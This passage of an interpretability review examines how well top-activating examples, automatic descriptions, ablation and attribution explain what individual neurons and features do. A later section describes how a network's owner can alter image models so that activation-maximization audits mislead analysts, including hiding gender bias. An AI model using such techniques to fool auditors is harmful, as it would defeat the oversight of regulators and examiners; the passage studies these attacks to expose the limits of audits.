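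But every passage in this comparison activated the neuron, so the test didn't penalize descriptions for also covering topics that don't activate it. This gives broad descriptions an advantage. ROTATE combines descriptions of up to 50 directions, so its descriptions may well be broader than those it beat.

Weights alone can also mislead. For a transcoder feature that responds to the word "all", *Circuit Insights* found that the closest tokens by weight were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The paper's weight-based method, WeightLens, therefore runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. After this check, 58.8% of features in GPT-2 still had descriptions, but only 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B did, largely because many features respond to a context instead of a particular word.

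### False positives and false negatives

A description can predict an activation that doesn't occur, or fail to predict one that does. Huang and colleagues measured both errors for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure the first, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. To measure the second, they collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

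Only 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Another, described as responding to the names of scientists and artists, responded to Einstein but not to Stephen Hawking. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random had no success, so the real ones did contain information. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero.

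Within this group, a higher original score did not mean fewer errors. Huang and colleagues explain why using the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error can affect the score only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

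Labels for image neurons have the same problem. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) chose labels that separated the photographs that activated a neuron strongly from those that activated it weakly, then searched the web for new images of each label. One label, "plank, casserole", separated 99.8% of the original photographs correctly, but only 3.75% of its new images activated the neuron strongly.

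In a layer of 64 neurons, 20 labels passed the test, which required at least 80% of the new images for a label to bring its neuron to 80% of the neuron's maximum. A label could pass even if its neuron also responded strongly to many images for other labels. The neuron labelled "building" reached 80% of its maximum on 89% of the building images, but also on 72% of the images for other labels. A neuron labelled "crosswalk" was much more specific, reaching that level on 89% of the crosswalk images and 29% of the others.

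False positives matter even more when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a description correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of silent ones. It scores 0.9 on a test with equal numbers of each. But if the neuron is active on only one passage in 1,000, then in a million passages the description correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 active ones and wrongly flags 99,900 of the 999,000 silent ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged passages activate the neuron, so an auditor who used the description to find such passages would be wrong nearly every time.

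### Descriptions of untrained models

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. This held across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

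One likely reason is that text, like customer records, has patterns of its own that carry through random weights. A feature can respond to only one word, and a description that names that word will then predict the feature almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues tested features, not neurons, so ordinary neurons in a random model might score lower. But the untrained image network that scored above chance suggests the problem isn't limited to features.

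A good score on new inputs is therefore evidence that a description predicts when a unit is active, at least on inputs like those in the test. To attribute the pattern to training, researchers again need to compare the model with an untrained copy. Heap and colleagues also recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, since random weights produce a response to one particular word much more easily than a response to an idea that many different words can express.

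## What happens when the excited neurons are changed

A description can predict a neuron's activation perfectly even if the model makes no use of that activation. To find out whether it does, researchers change the neuron while the model is running and measure what happens to the output. In ablation, they replace its activation with a fixed value $b$, usually zero or the neuron's average over reference data. The effect on the output $y$ for observation $x$ is

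$$\Delta_j(x) = y(x) - y\bigl(x;\ a_j \leftarrow b\bigr)$$

They steer a neuron by multiplying its activation by a chosen number $\alpha$. Doubling the activation strengthens the neuron's effect, a negative $\alpha$ reverses it, and $\alpha = 0$ is the same as ablating the neuron to zero.

The four neurons in the invented fraud network feed directly into the output, so ablating them by setting each to its average would only confirm the contributions already calculated from the weights. In a deep network, the weights give only an estimate of a neuron's effect, and ablation measures the actual change in the output. Steering also tests what the neuron does. If a neuron stands for Texas, weakening it should make a language model name another state's capital, not just make its answers worse.

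### How interventions mislead

Ablation can put the network into a state that no real observation produces. If neuron A outputs about 50 for every customer, with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero moves it 50 standard deviations from its usual level. If the predictions then collapse, this shows that later neurons need an input near 50, but not that A distinguishes one customer from another. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are a real example, because the model needs them only as constants. Replacing a neuron's output with its average is safer but can also produce an unnatural state. If two neurons always output either 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, setting both to their average of 1 creates a combination that never occurs.

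Other neurons can also compensate for a removed one. Suppose the fraud score rises by 1 if at least one of two neurons fires. For a customer who activates both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. An analyst who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Researchers often test a group of neurons twice, first removing the group and then removing all the others. *Sparse Transformer* reports both tests for 16 prompts in a small language model. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave its predicted word. Removing groups of 20 neurons cut this probability to a median of 12% of its original value, but in five of the 16 cases more than a fifth remained. For some prompts, a small group could produce the prediction alone, but the word kept a substantial share of its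 probability when that group was removed, so other neurons must have supported it too.

### How much the strongest activations matter

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how a neuron's effect is divided between its strong and weak activations. They set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 photographs. Averaging the two changes gives the channel's impact $I_k$ on a photograph. They then sorted the photographs by the channel's activation and calculated what share of its total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

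$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{|D|} |I_k(x_{(j)})|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of photographs and $x_{(1)}$ is the one that activates the channel most. These are the averages over all channels, with a last column that divides each share by the proportion of photographs:

| Most strongly activating photographs | Share of total impact | Impact per photograph, relative to the average |
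|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 1.5 |

A channel matters more on the photographs that excite it most, but these are so few that an analyst who looks at the top 100 sees less than 2% of the channel's effect. The effect was more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of photographs accounted for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

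Weaker activations can have a different meaning. Channel 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. They tested each description by replacing the channel's activations with the ones it predicts. On their scale, a score of 1 means that this replacement does no damage, and 0 means that it does as much damage as replacing the activation with its average. Descriptions from three methods that concentrate on strong activations scored at most about 0.02. The weighted sums scored 0.07, so they still miss nearly all of the effect.

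This measure of impact probably favours weak activations. Setting a channel to zero removes its contribution for almost every photograph, and taking absolute values makes small helpful and harmful changes add up instead of cancelling.

In their November 2026 work on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations matter much more than weak ones, most of which they could remove with little effect on the model's error. Replacing strong activations with values simulated from a written description undid 73% of the ablation damage that any such replacement could have undone. This percentage can't be compared directly with the 0.07, because it covers only strong activations and uses a more lenient ceiling. The earlier study silenced a single channel on all photographs, while the newer one silenced the weakest neurons on each piece of text and measured average error, which lets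 improvements offset losses. Both found that stronger activations matter more, but the newer study is the better guide to how little weak activations matter on average in current language models.

An average can still hide a second function, such as channel 136's response to dogs. An analyst who silenced that channel completely to study skiing would also disturb the network's response to dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron in separate ranges with little overlap. Changing the neuron only within one concept's range did much less damage to other concepts than silencing it completely.

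### Early comparisons of activation and attribution

Attribution means estimating contribution, for example as activation times gradient. Several older studies compared neurons chosen by attribution with neurons chosen by activation alone.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looked for neurons that help a language model recall particular facts. It selected about four neurons per fact by activation and, separately, about four by attribution. Two facts of different kinds shared an average of 1.92 neurons when the neurons were selected by activation, and 0.09 when they were selected by attribution. Nearly half of the most active neurons were therefore active for unrelated facts, much as neuron A is active for all customers.

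*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compared eight ways of picking ten neurons for each sentence and switched the chosen neurons off. Switching off the ten picked by the best method lowered the probability of the correct word from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2. Choosing neurons by the size of their activation alone was not useful, partly because a very active neuron may support a competing word.

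Choosing neurons by their descriptions did not work well either. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, changing neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about the same effect as changing random ones. They also found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, though later work has found neurons that do have this effect.

### A small circuit for choosing a verb

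In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which should continue with "has". They wanted to explain $m$, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

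Their attribution method, RelP, gives neuron $v$ the score

$$\text{RelP}_v = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ the changed one. A neuron that responds equally to both sentences scores zero, however active it is. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes certain quantities at their values for this sentence, such as how much attention each word pays to the others, so that most of what remains is linear. This avoids the usual problem that a gradient describes only very small changes.

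RelP also corrects for multiplication. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP halves the gradients, so each number gets 6 and the total is 12. It needs one backward pass through the model, and in almost every setting it found better circuits than integrated gradients did with ten passes.

Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, then tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. They kept the circuit $C$, set all other neurons to their averages, and calculated

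$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron at its average. For example, if the full model favours the right verb by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.8 and the model with all neurons averaged by 1, faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should be close to zero.

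A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has 458,752 neurons. The circuit sizes count a neuron separately at each word of the sentence, so the number of different neurons may be lower. However, the tests covered a choice between two verb forms in four fixed patterns, and the circuit leaves out the attention mechanism, which carries information about the subject to the verb.

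### Steering from Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin".

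Researchers multiplied the activations in each group of neurons by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's first choice of answer for five of the six groups, all except the one for the general idea of a state. Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, as we should expect if those neurons represent Texas. This result is much more specific than a change to just any answer, which might happen after multiplying almost any important neurons by −4.

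They also multiplied the activation of one neuron in the group for saying a capital by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. So changing a single neuron can sometimes redirect an answer, which did not happen in the 2023 experiments.

The text that excites a neuron most can fail to show the neuron's part in a calculation. One neuron helps a model add, and in a set of 10,000 addition problems, its contribution almost perfectly distinguished sums ending in 1 from all others. But its automatic description, based on ordinary text, mentions the word "and" before lists.

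High attribution scores can mislead as well. The questions about capitals had no paired sentence, so RelP compared each activation with zero. Twelve neurons then appeared in circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text. Arora and colleagues removed them by hand because they are always active. Subtracting each neuron's average activation would have lowered the scores of any that are nearly constant, as it does for neuron A.

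The paper doesn't compare RelP with ranking by activation. It points out that when Anthropic published its 2025 method for drawing graphs of features, the comparison with ordinary neurons used only neurons selected by activation. That may have made neurons look less useful than they are.

### Groups of neurons that recur across texts

Arora and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, let the neurons determine which behaviours to study. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B and proceeded in three steps:

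1. For each text, score every neuron by its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted next word, ignoring the sign, and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they make the list together much more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect.
3. Use a clustering program to divide the resulting network of links into groups, called communities, of at most 128 neurons.

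The researchers tested the communities on another ten million texts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how much each ablation changed the model's predictions. If the model was certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability fell by about half. A community counted as explaining a prediction if it met three conditions. Removing the community had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Removing nearly all neurons in the tested layers also had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the community and removing the other neurons in those layers had to cause a divergence of at most 0.2. In the last two tests, neurons that rank high on more than a fifth of all texts stayed on.

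One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers did less damage than removing only the six, with a median of 3.15. This is probably because the remaining neurons pushed the prediction further in the wrong direction without the six to counteract them.

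Other communities were similarly small. Eight neurons support addition and 42 support multiplication, while two hold down the probability of the word "fraction".

Removing one neuron at a time would have missed the "an" community. Shilov and colleagues turned off the other neurons in those layers, then removed every possible combination of the community's six. Removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing all six raised it to 4.56, but keeping only neuron 11,888 in layer 14 prevented most of that increase, giving 0.68. In another community, which copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The one-at-a-time ablations in ResNet-50 may therefore have underestimated the importance of channels that have substitutes.

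At least one community passed all three tests in 10.3% of texts, but this only requires a community to account for the work of one layer. Communities accounted for at least 12 layers in 3.3% of texts. Most communities complete common phrases or suppress particular words, and fewer than 4% retrieve facts or do calculations. The texts in which no community passed may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the method may have missed small groups. It covers only the last position in the text, and each run of the clustering program puts a neuron in only one group.

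Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search with other ways of ranking neurons, using one million texts. This is the most direct comparison of activation with attribution:

| Ranking used to find communities | Share of texts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
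| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Ranking by activation explained about a quarter as many texts as ranking by activation times gradient. Standardising did not help, so the arbitrary scale of each neuron is not the only problem with ranking by activation. The shuffled communities are a demanding baseline, because they contain neurons that the best method had already identified as influential, but in the wrong groups. Rankings by activation may therefore be somewhat better than chance. Activation is also useful alongside the gradient, since multiplying the two raised the share of texts explained from 6.31% with the gradient alone to 9.94%.

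### When the most excited neurons are the most responsible

How well strong activation indicates influence depends on the direction of the search. It is a fairly good sign when comparing many observations for one neuron, because a neuron that fires more strongly has a larger effect in the same direction. Results from ResNet-50 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fit this, although the top examples may account for only a small share of what the neuron does.

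When comparing many neurons on one observation, as in the 2017 drawing, activation is a poor guide to how much changing each neuron would affect the output. Ranking neurons by activation gives the same order as ranking them by effect only if a given rise above the usual level has about the same effect on the output in every neuron, and if no other neuron can compensate for the change. Sorting by activation checks neither condition. A unit's connections to later parts of the network are a better guide. In a preliminary note from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model.

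An analyst studying a fraudulent customer should rank the neurons by multiplying each one's difference from its average activation by the gradient of the fraud score with respect to that neuron. The analyst should then set the highest-ranked neurons to their averages, both one at a time and all together. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active neurons gives a baseline. If the score falls only when all the chosen neurons change at once, the customer's fraud score depends on the group, and no single neuron in it should be marked in red.

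## Whether the results survive small changes to the data or the model

Hall and colleagues also claim that maximum activation analysis can test a model's stability. They consider stability tests perhaps the most important check on a machine learning model beyond the traditional ones, because a small change in the input can drastically change the prediction. A list of the units that respond most strongly would be a good tool for this if it changed only when the model began to treat the customer differently.

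### Small changes to the input

The list can change while the decision stays the same, and the reverse. In the invented fraud network, neurons B and D have outgoing weights of 0.1 and 2.0. Suppose the bank flags a customer if these two neurons raise the fraud score by at least 1.5, and the other neurons don't change:

| Change | B, activation (standardised) | D, activation (standardised) | Top neuron | Rise in fraud score | Decision |
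|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 (4.0) | 0.9 (3.5) | B | 1.60 | Flag |
| B falls by 0.4 | 2.0 (3.2) | 0.9 (3.5) | D | 1.56 | Flag |
| D falls by 0.1 | 2.4 (4.0) | 0.8 (3.0) | B | 1.40 | Do not flag |

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) measures how close each neuron is to changing the decision. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ in a neuron's output that makes the network misclassify the input:

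$$s_j(x) = \min\bigl\{|\delta| : \text{adding } \delta \text{ to neuron } j \text{ changes the class of } x\bigr\}$$

For this customer, D only has to fall by slightly more than 0.05, a quarter of its standard deviation, whereas B would have to fall by more than 1.0, or two standard deviations. The ranking contains no information about these distances.

Experiments on small input changes mostly use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compared activations before and after such attacks. When an attack succeeded, the neurons important for the true class became less active, and those important for the wrong class became more active. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (2021) compared the five most important neurons in a layer for original and attacked inputs. After a successful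 defence, the network used neurons similar to those it used for the original inputs.

In these cases the model's internal activity changed along with its prediction, as Hall and colleagues would hope. But both papers chose neurons by their importance to the classification, and a list based on activation alone might change differently. The results also reveal little about ordinary errors, such as a mistyped age, because an attacker looks for the most damaging change available.

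Sometimes the list should change. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) describes two neurons in InceptionV1 that detect shapes at particular angles. Rotating a race car in the picture strongly changes their activations, as it should. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that small edits to a text usually change its meaning only slightly, but deleting the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse its meaning. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the list.

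When customers' behaviour changes over time, their scores also depend on which period supplies the reference data. Suppose a neuron for purchases abroad has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in winter, and its mean rises to 1.4 in the summer holidays. A typical summer customer then scores 2.0 against the winter data and 0 against the summer data. Comparing with winter shows that customers have changed, and comparing with summer shows which customers are unusual now. The network itself has not changed, because its weights are the same in both seasons.

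### Neurons that recur after retraining

Banks also retrain their models. If training starts from scratch, neuron 12 in the new network need not do the same thing as neuron 12 in the old one, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves every prediction the same. Researchers therefore match neurons by their activations instead of their numbers.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each version. For neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron $j$ in each of the other four models $m$ and calculated

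$$u_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. Subtracting $\bar\rho$ removes the similarity that a random mixture would also show. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $u_i$ was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in the small model. Those that passed were usually inactive but occasionally activated strongly, and most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. At least one universal neuron responded to each of 18 of the 26 letters.

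The threshold is demanding, and Gurnee and colleagues say it has no principled basis. Suppose one network has separate neurons for two independent, equally variable concepts, and another has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. Both networks hold the same information, but each neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in the other network. If the random mixtures reach 0.3, subtracting that leaves a score of 0.41, which is below the threshold. The low percentages therefore show that individual neurons seldom recur, but not that the networks work in different ways.

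*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. A threshold of 0.4 would have raised the later figure to 11.33%, and a threshold of 0.6 would have lowered it to 2.41%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next. This is encouraging for a bank that continues training an existing network instead of starting again, although a neuron could remain universal while its response changed.

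Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal neurons greatly changed the models' predictions, while removing all the others, about 94% of the neurons, changed them very little. This result is surprising and needs replication. If it holds, the predictions depend mostly on the few neurons that recur.

It is unclear whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the difference between the two sizes of GPT-2 could come from the baseline, which is the best random match. If a neuron's best real match is 0.7 in both models but its best random match rises from 0.15 to 0.25, its score falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and it no longer counts as universal even though it recurs just as well.

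Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided this baseline and studied much larger models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. They compared different families of models and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. The number of shared neurons $R$ grew with the total number $N$ as

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

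With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion shared falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had hardly any matches. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because the models differed in design and training data, and a best match counted even if the correlation was weak.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition. If the importance of the $r$-th most important concept is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, the number of concepts with a neuron of their own grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The rest share neurons, in combinations that differ from network to network. One test of a single neuron shared across networks fits this account. When they used the neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several languages, it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means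 no false positives or false negatives. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but was not shared across networks scored 0.09.

Networks that perform about equally well can also treat individual observations differently. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) took 20 pairs of networks with different training histories and gave both members of each pair the same further training. Their average accuracies ended at 98.60% and 98.48%, but they disagreed on 2.74% of predictions, and their internal representations still differed. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they could have disagreed on at most about 2.9% of predictions, which suggests they made few of the same mistakes.

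### Retrained autoencoders

Auditors who use sparse autoencoder features have to check the autoencoder as well as the model, because retraining the autoencoder can change the features even when the model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% of them recurred.

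Larger autoencoders reproduce a smaller share of their features when retrained with a different seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match under another seed when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the recurring features carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the wording. An auditor can therefore place more trust in a feature that appears in several autoencoders.

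### Trees grown on resampled data

A random forest grows each tree on a different bootstrap sample, so comparing its trees shows how resampling the data affects them. A tree's structure can change a great deal between samples because the software picks the best split at each branching point, and a split that is narrowly the best in one sample may not be in another.

Suppose that, among 100 customers, a split on recent purchases misclassifies 20 and a split on account age misclassifies 21. Only the purchases split is wrong on 7 customers, and only the account age split is wrong on 8. If the tree starts with the split that makes fewer errors, it starts with purchases. But in about a third of bootstrap samples, account age makes fewer errors and comes first. The later splits then divide different groups of customers, so the rest of the tree can change too. The predictions may change much less,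 because the two splits agree on the other 85 customers.

Tree 17 in a retrained forest has no connection to tree 17 in the old one, so there is no point in checking whether the same tree still has the lowest residual for a customer. It makes more sense to compare which customers share leaves, or which variables occur together on decision paths. Basu and colleagues compared decision paths by counting how often a combination of variables reappeared in new bootstrap samples.

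In a fixed forest, a small change to a customer's record affects a tree only if it crosses one of the tree's thresholds. If a tree tests for more than two purchases, going from three to four makes no difference, but going from two to three can send the customer to a different leaf. Many trees may share a threshold, so one extra purchase can change all their residuals at once.

### Networks altered to mislead an analyst

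In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network's owner could deceive an analyst by changing what its neurons seem to detect. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, further to change which photographs activate its channels most while keeping its outputs the same.

The attack replaced nearly all of the top images across a whole layer, often with images of quite different things, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Another version brought pictures of goldfish into the top ten of many channels. Early layers were harder to alter, probably because the rest of the network depends on the edges and colours they detect. The attack also worked on EfficientNet, a newer image network.

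Much of each channel's behaviour survived the attack. In the last convolutional layer, the average rank correlation between the old and new activations was 0.53, so about 77% of image pairs kept their order. An analyst who sampled the whole range of activations would have a better chance of recognising the original behaviour than one who looked only at the top ten images. Artificial images made by gradient ascent also stayed largely the same, and one still suggested cats after most of the channel's top photographs showed goldfish. However, the attack did not target the artificial images, so this doesn't show that they are safe from attack.

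Nanfack and colleagues also made a biased model look fairer. They altered 200 neurons related to people so that many of these neurons had a more even mix of men and women in their top images. The model's accuracy and two measures of gender bias in its predictions stayed almost the same. A regulator who checked only the top images would therefore have got a better impression of the model, even though it was hardly any fairer.

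Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered the artificial images instead. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when an analyst uses gradient ascent on it. The unit combines the activations of a doughnut unit, $x$, and a feather unit, $y$:

$$N = \max(0,\ x - kz) + \max(0,\ y + kz - k)$$

A small classifier sets $z$ to 1 for photographs and 0 for artificial images, and $k$ is a large constant. If the doughnut activation $x$ is 3, the feather activation $y$ is 5 and $k$ is 10, the unit outputs 5 for a photograph and 3 for an artificial image. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 this way, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

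These experiments show that someone who controls a network can mislead an analyst, but not that ordinary training produces misleading networks. They matter most to outside auditors, and less to a bank examining a network it trained itself.

### Artificial images in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If an artificial image for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this in each layer with a rank correlation $s$ and put the result on a scale:

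$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{artificial, same class}} - s_{\text{photographs, different classes}}}{s_{\text{photographs, same class}} - s_{\text{photographs, different classes}}}$$

A value of 1 means that an artificial image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. The value was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, photographs from a dataset with none of the network's classes still resembled others of their own class much more closely than the artificial images resembled photographs of theirs. So the fact that artificial images are unlike anything in the training data doesn't alone explain the result.

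This result comes from an ordinary network, but it covers only one network and ten classes. Geirhos and colleagues argue, but do not show experimentally, that strongly activating photographs would pass the same check because the network processes them like other natural images. Photographs that pass can still be a poor explanation. The photographs of a dog with a tennis ball would pass without showing which of the two the channel detects.

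### What the strongest examples can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from a unit's extremes. Suppose an analyst knows which inputs give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ for every other input. Always guessing halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no method of prediction, $D$, can guarantee anything better. For some unit with the same extremes,

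$$\max_x |f(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two units that look the same to the analyst. Suppose both output 0 for a customer with no purchases in the past hour and 10 for a customer with twenty purchases. The first unit stays at 0 up to ten purchases and then rises steadily to 10, while the second rises steadily to 10 by the tenth purchase and stays there. At ten purchases, one outputs 0 and the other 10, so the analyst can't tell whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, and any prediction is wrong by at least 5 for one of the units.

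The theorem holds for neural networks in general. Knowing that the activation never falls as purchases increase doesn't help, but knowing how steeply it can rise may. If each additional purchase can add at most 0.5, an activation that goes from 0 to 10 over 20 purchases must rise in a straight line, and the analyst can predict every value exactly. But a limit of 1 per purchase allows both units in the example.

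Geirhos and colleagues say the argument extends to a list of top-activating examples, because two units can have the same five or ten strongest inputs but respond differently to others. The argument does not rule out methods that use more information, such as examples from the whole range of activations or the network's weights.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which people used strong examples to predict a unit's response to new photographs. A person can be right about most units in trained networks without being able to tell which ones are exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues don't establish how common the exceptions are in ordinary networks. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but whether training tends to produce them may depend on the data.

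They did find some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the direction of gradient ascent turned over its first steps, and people predicted the units with smaller turns more accurately. The correlation was a modest −0.36, and another measure of simplicity, based on the whole path, showed no clear relationship.
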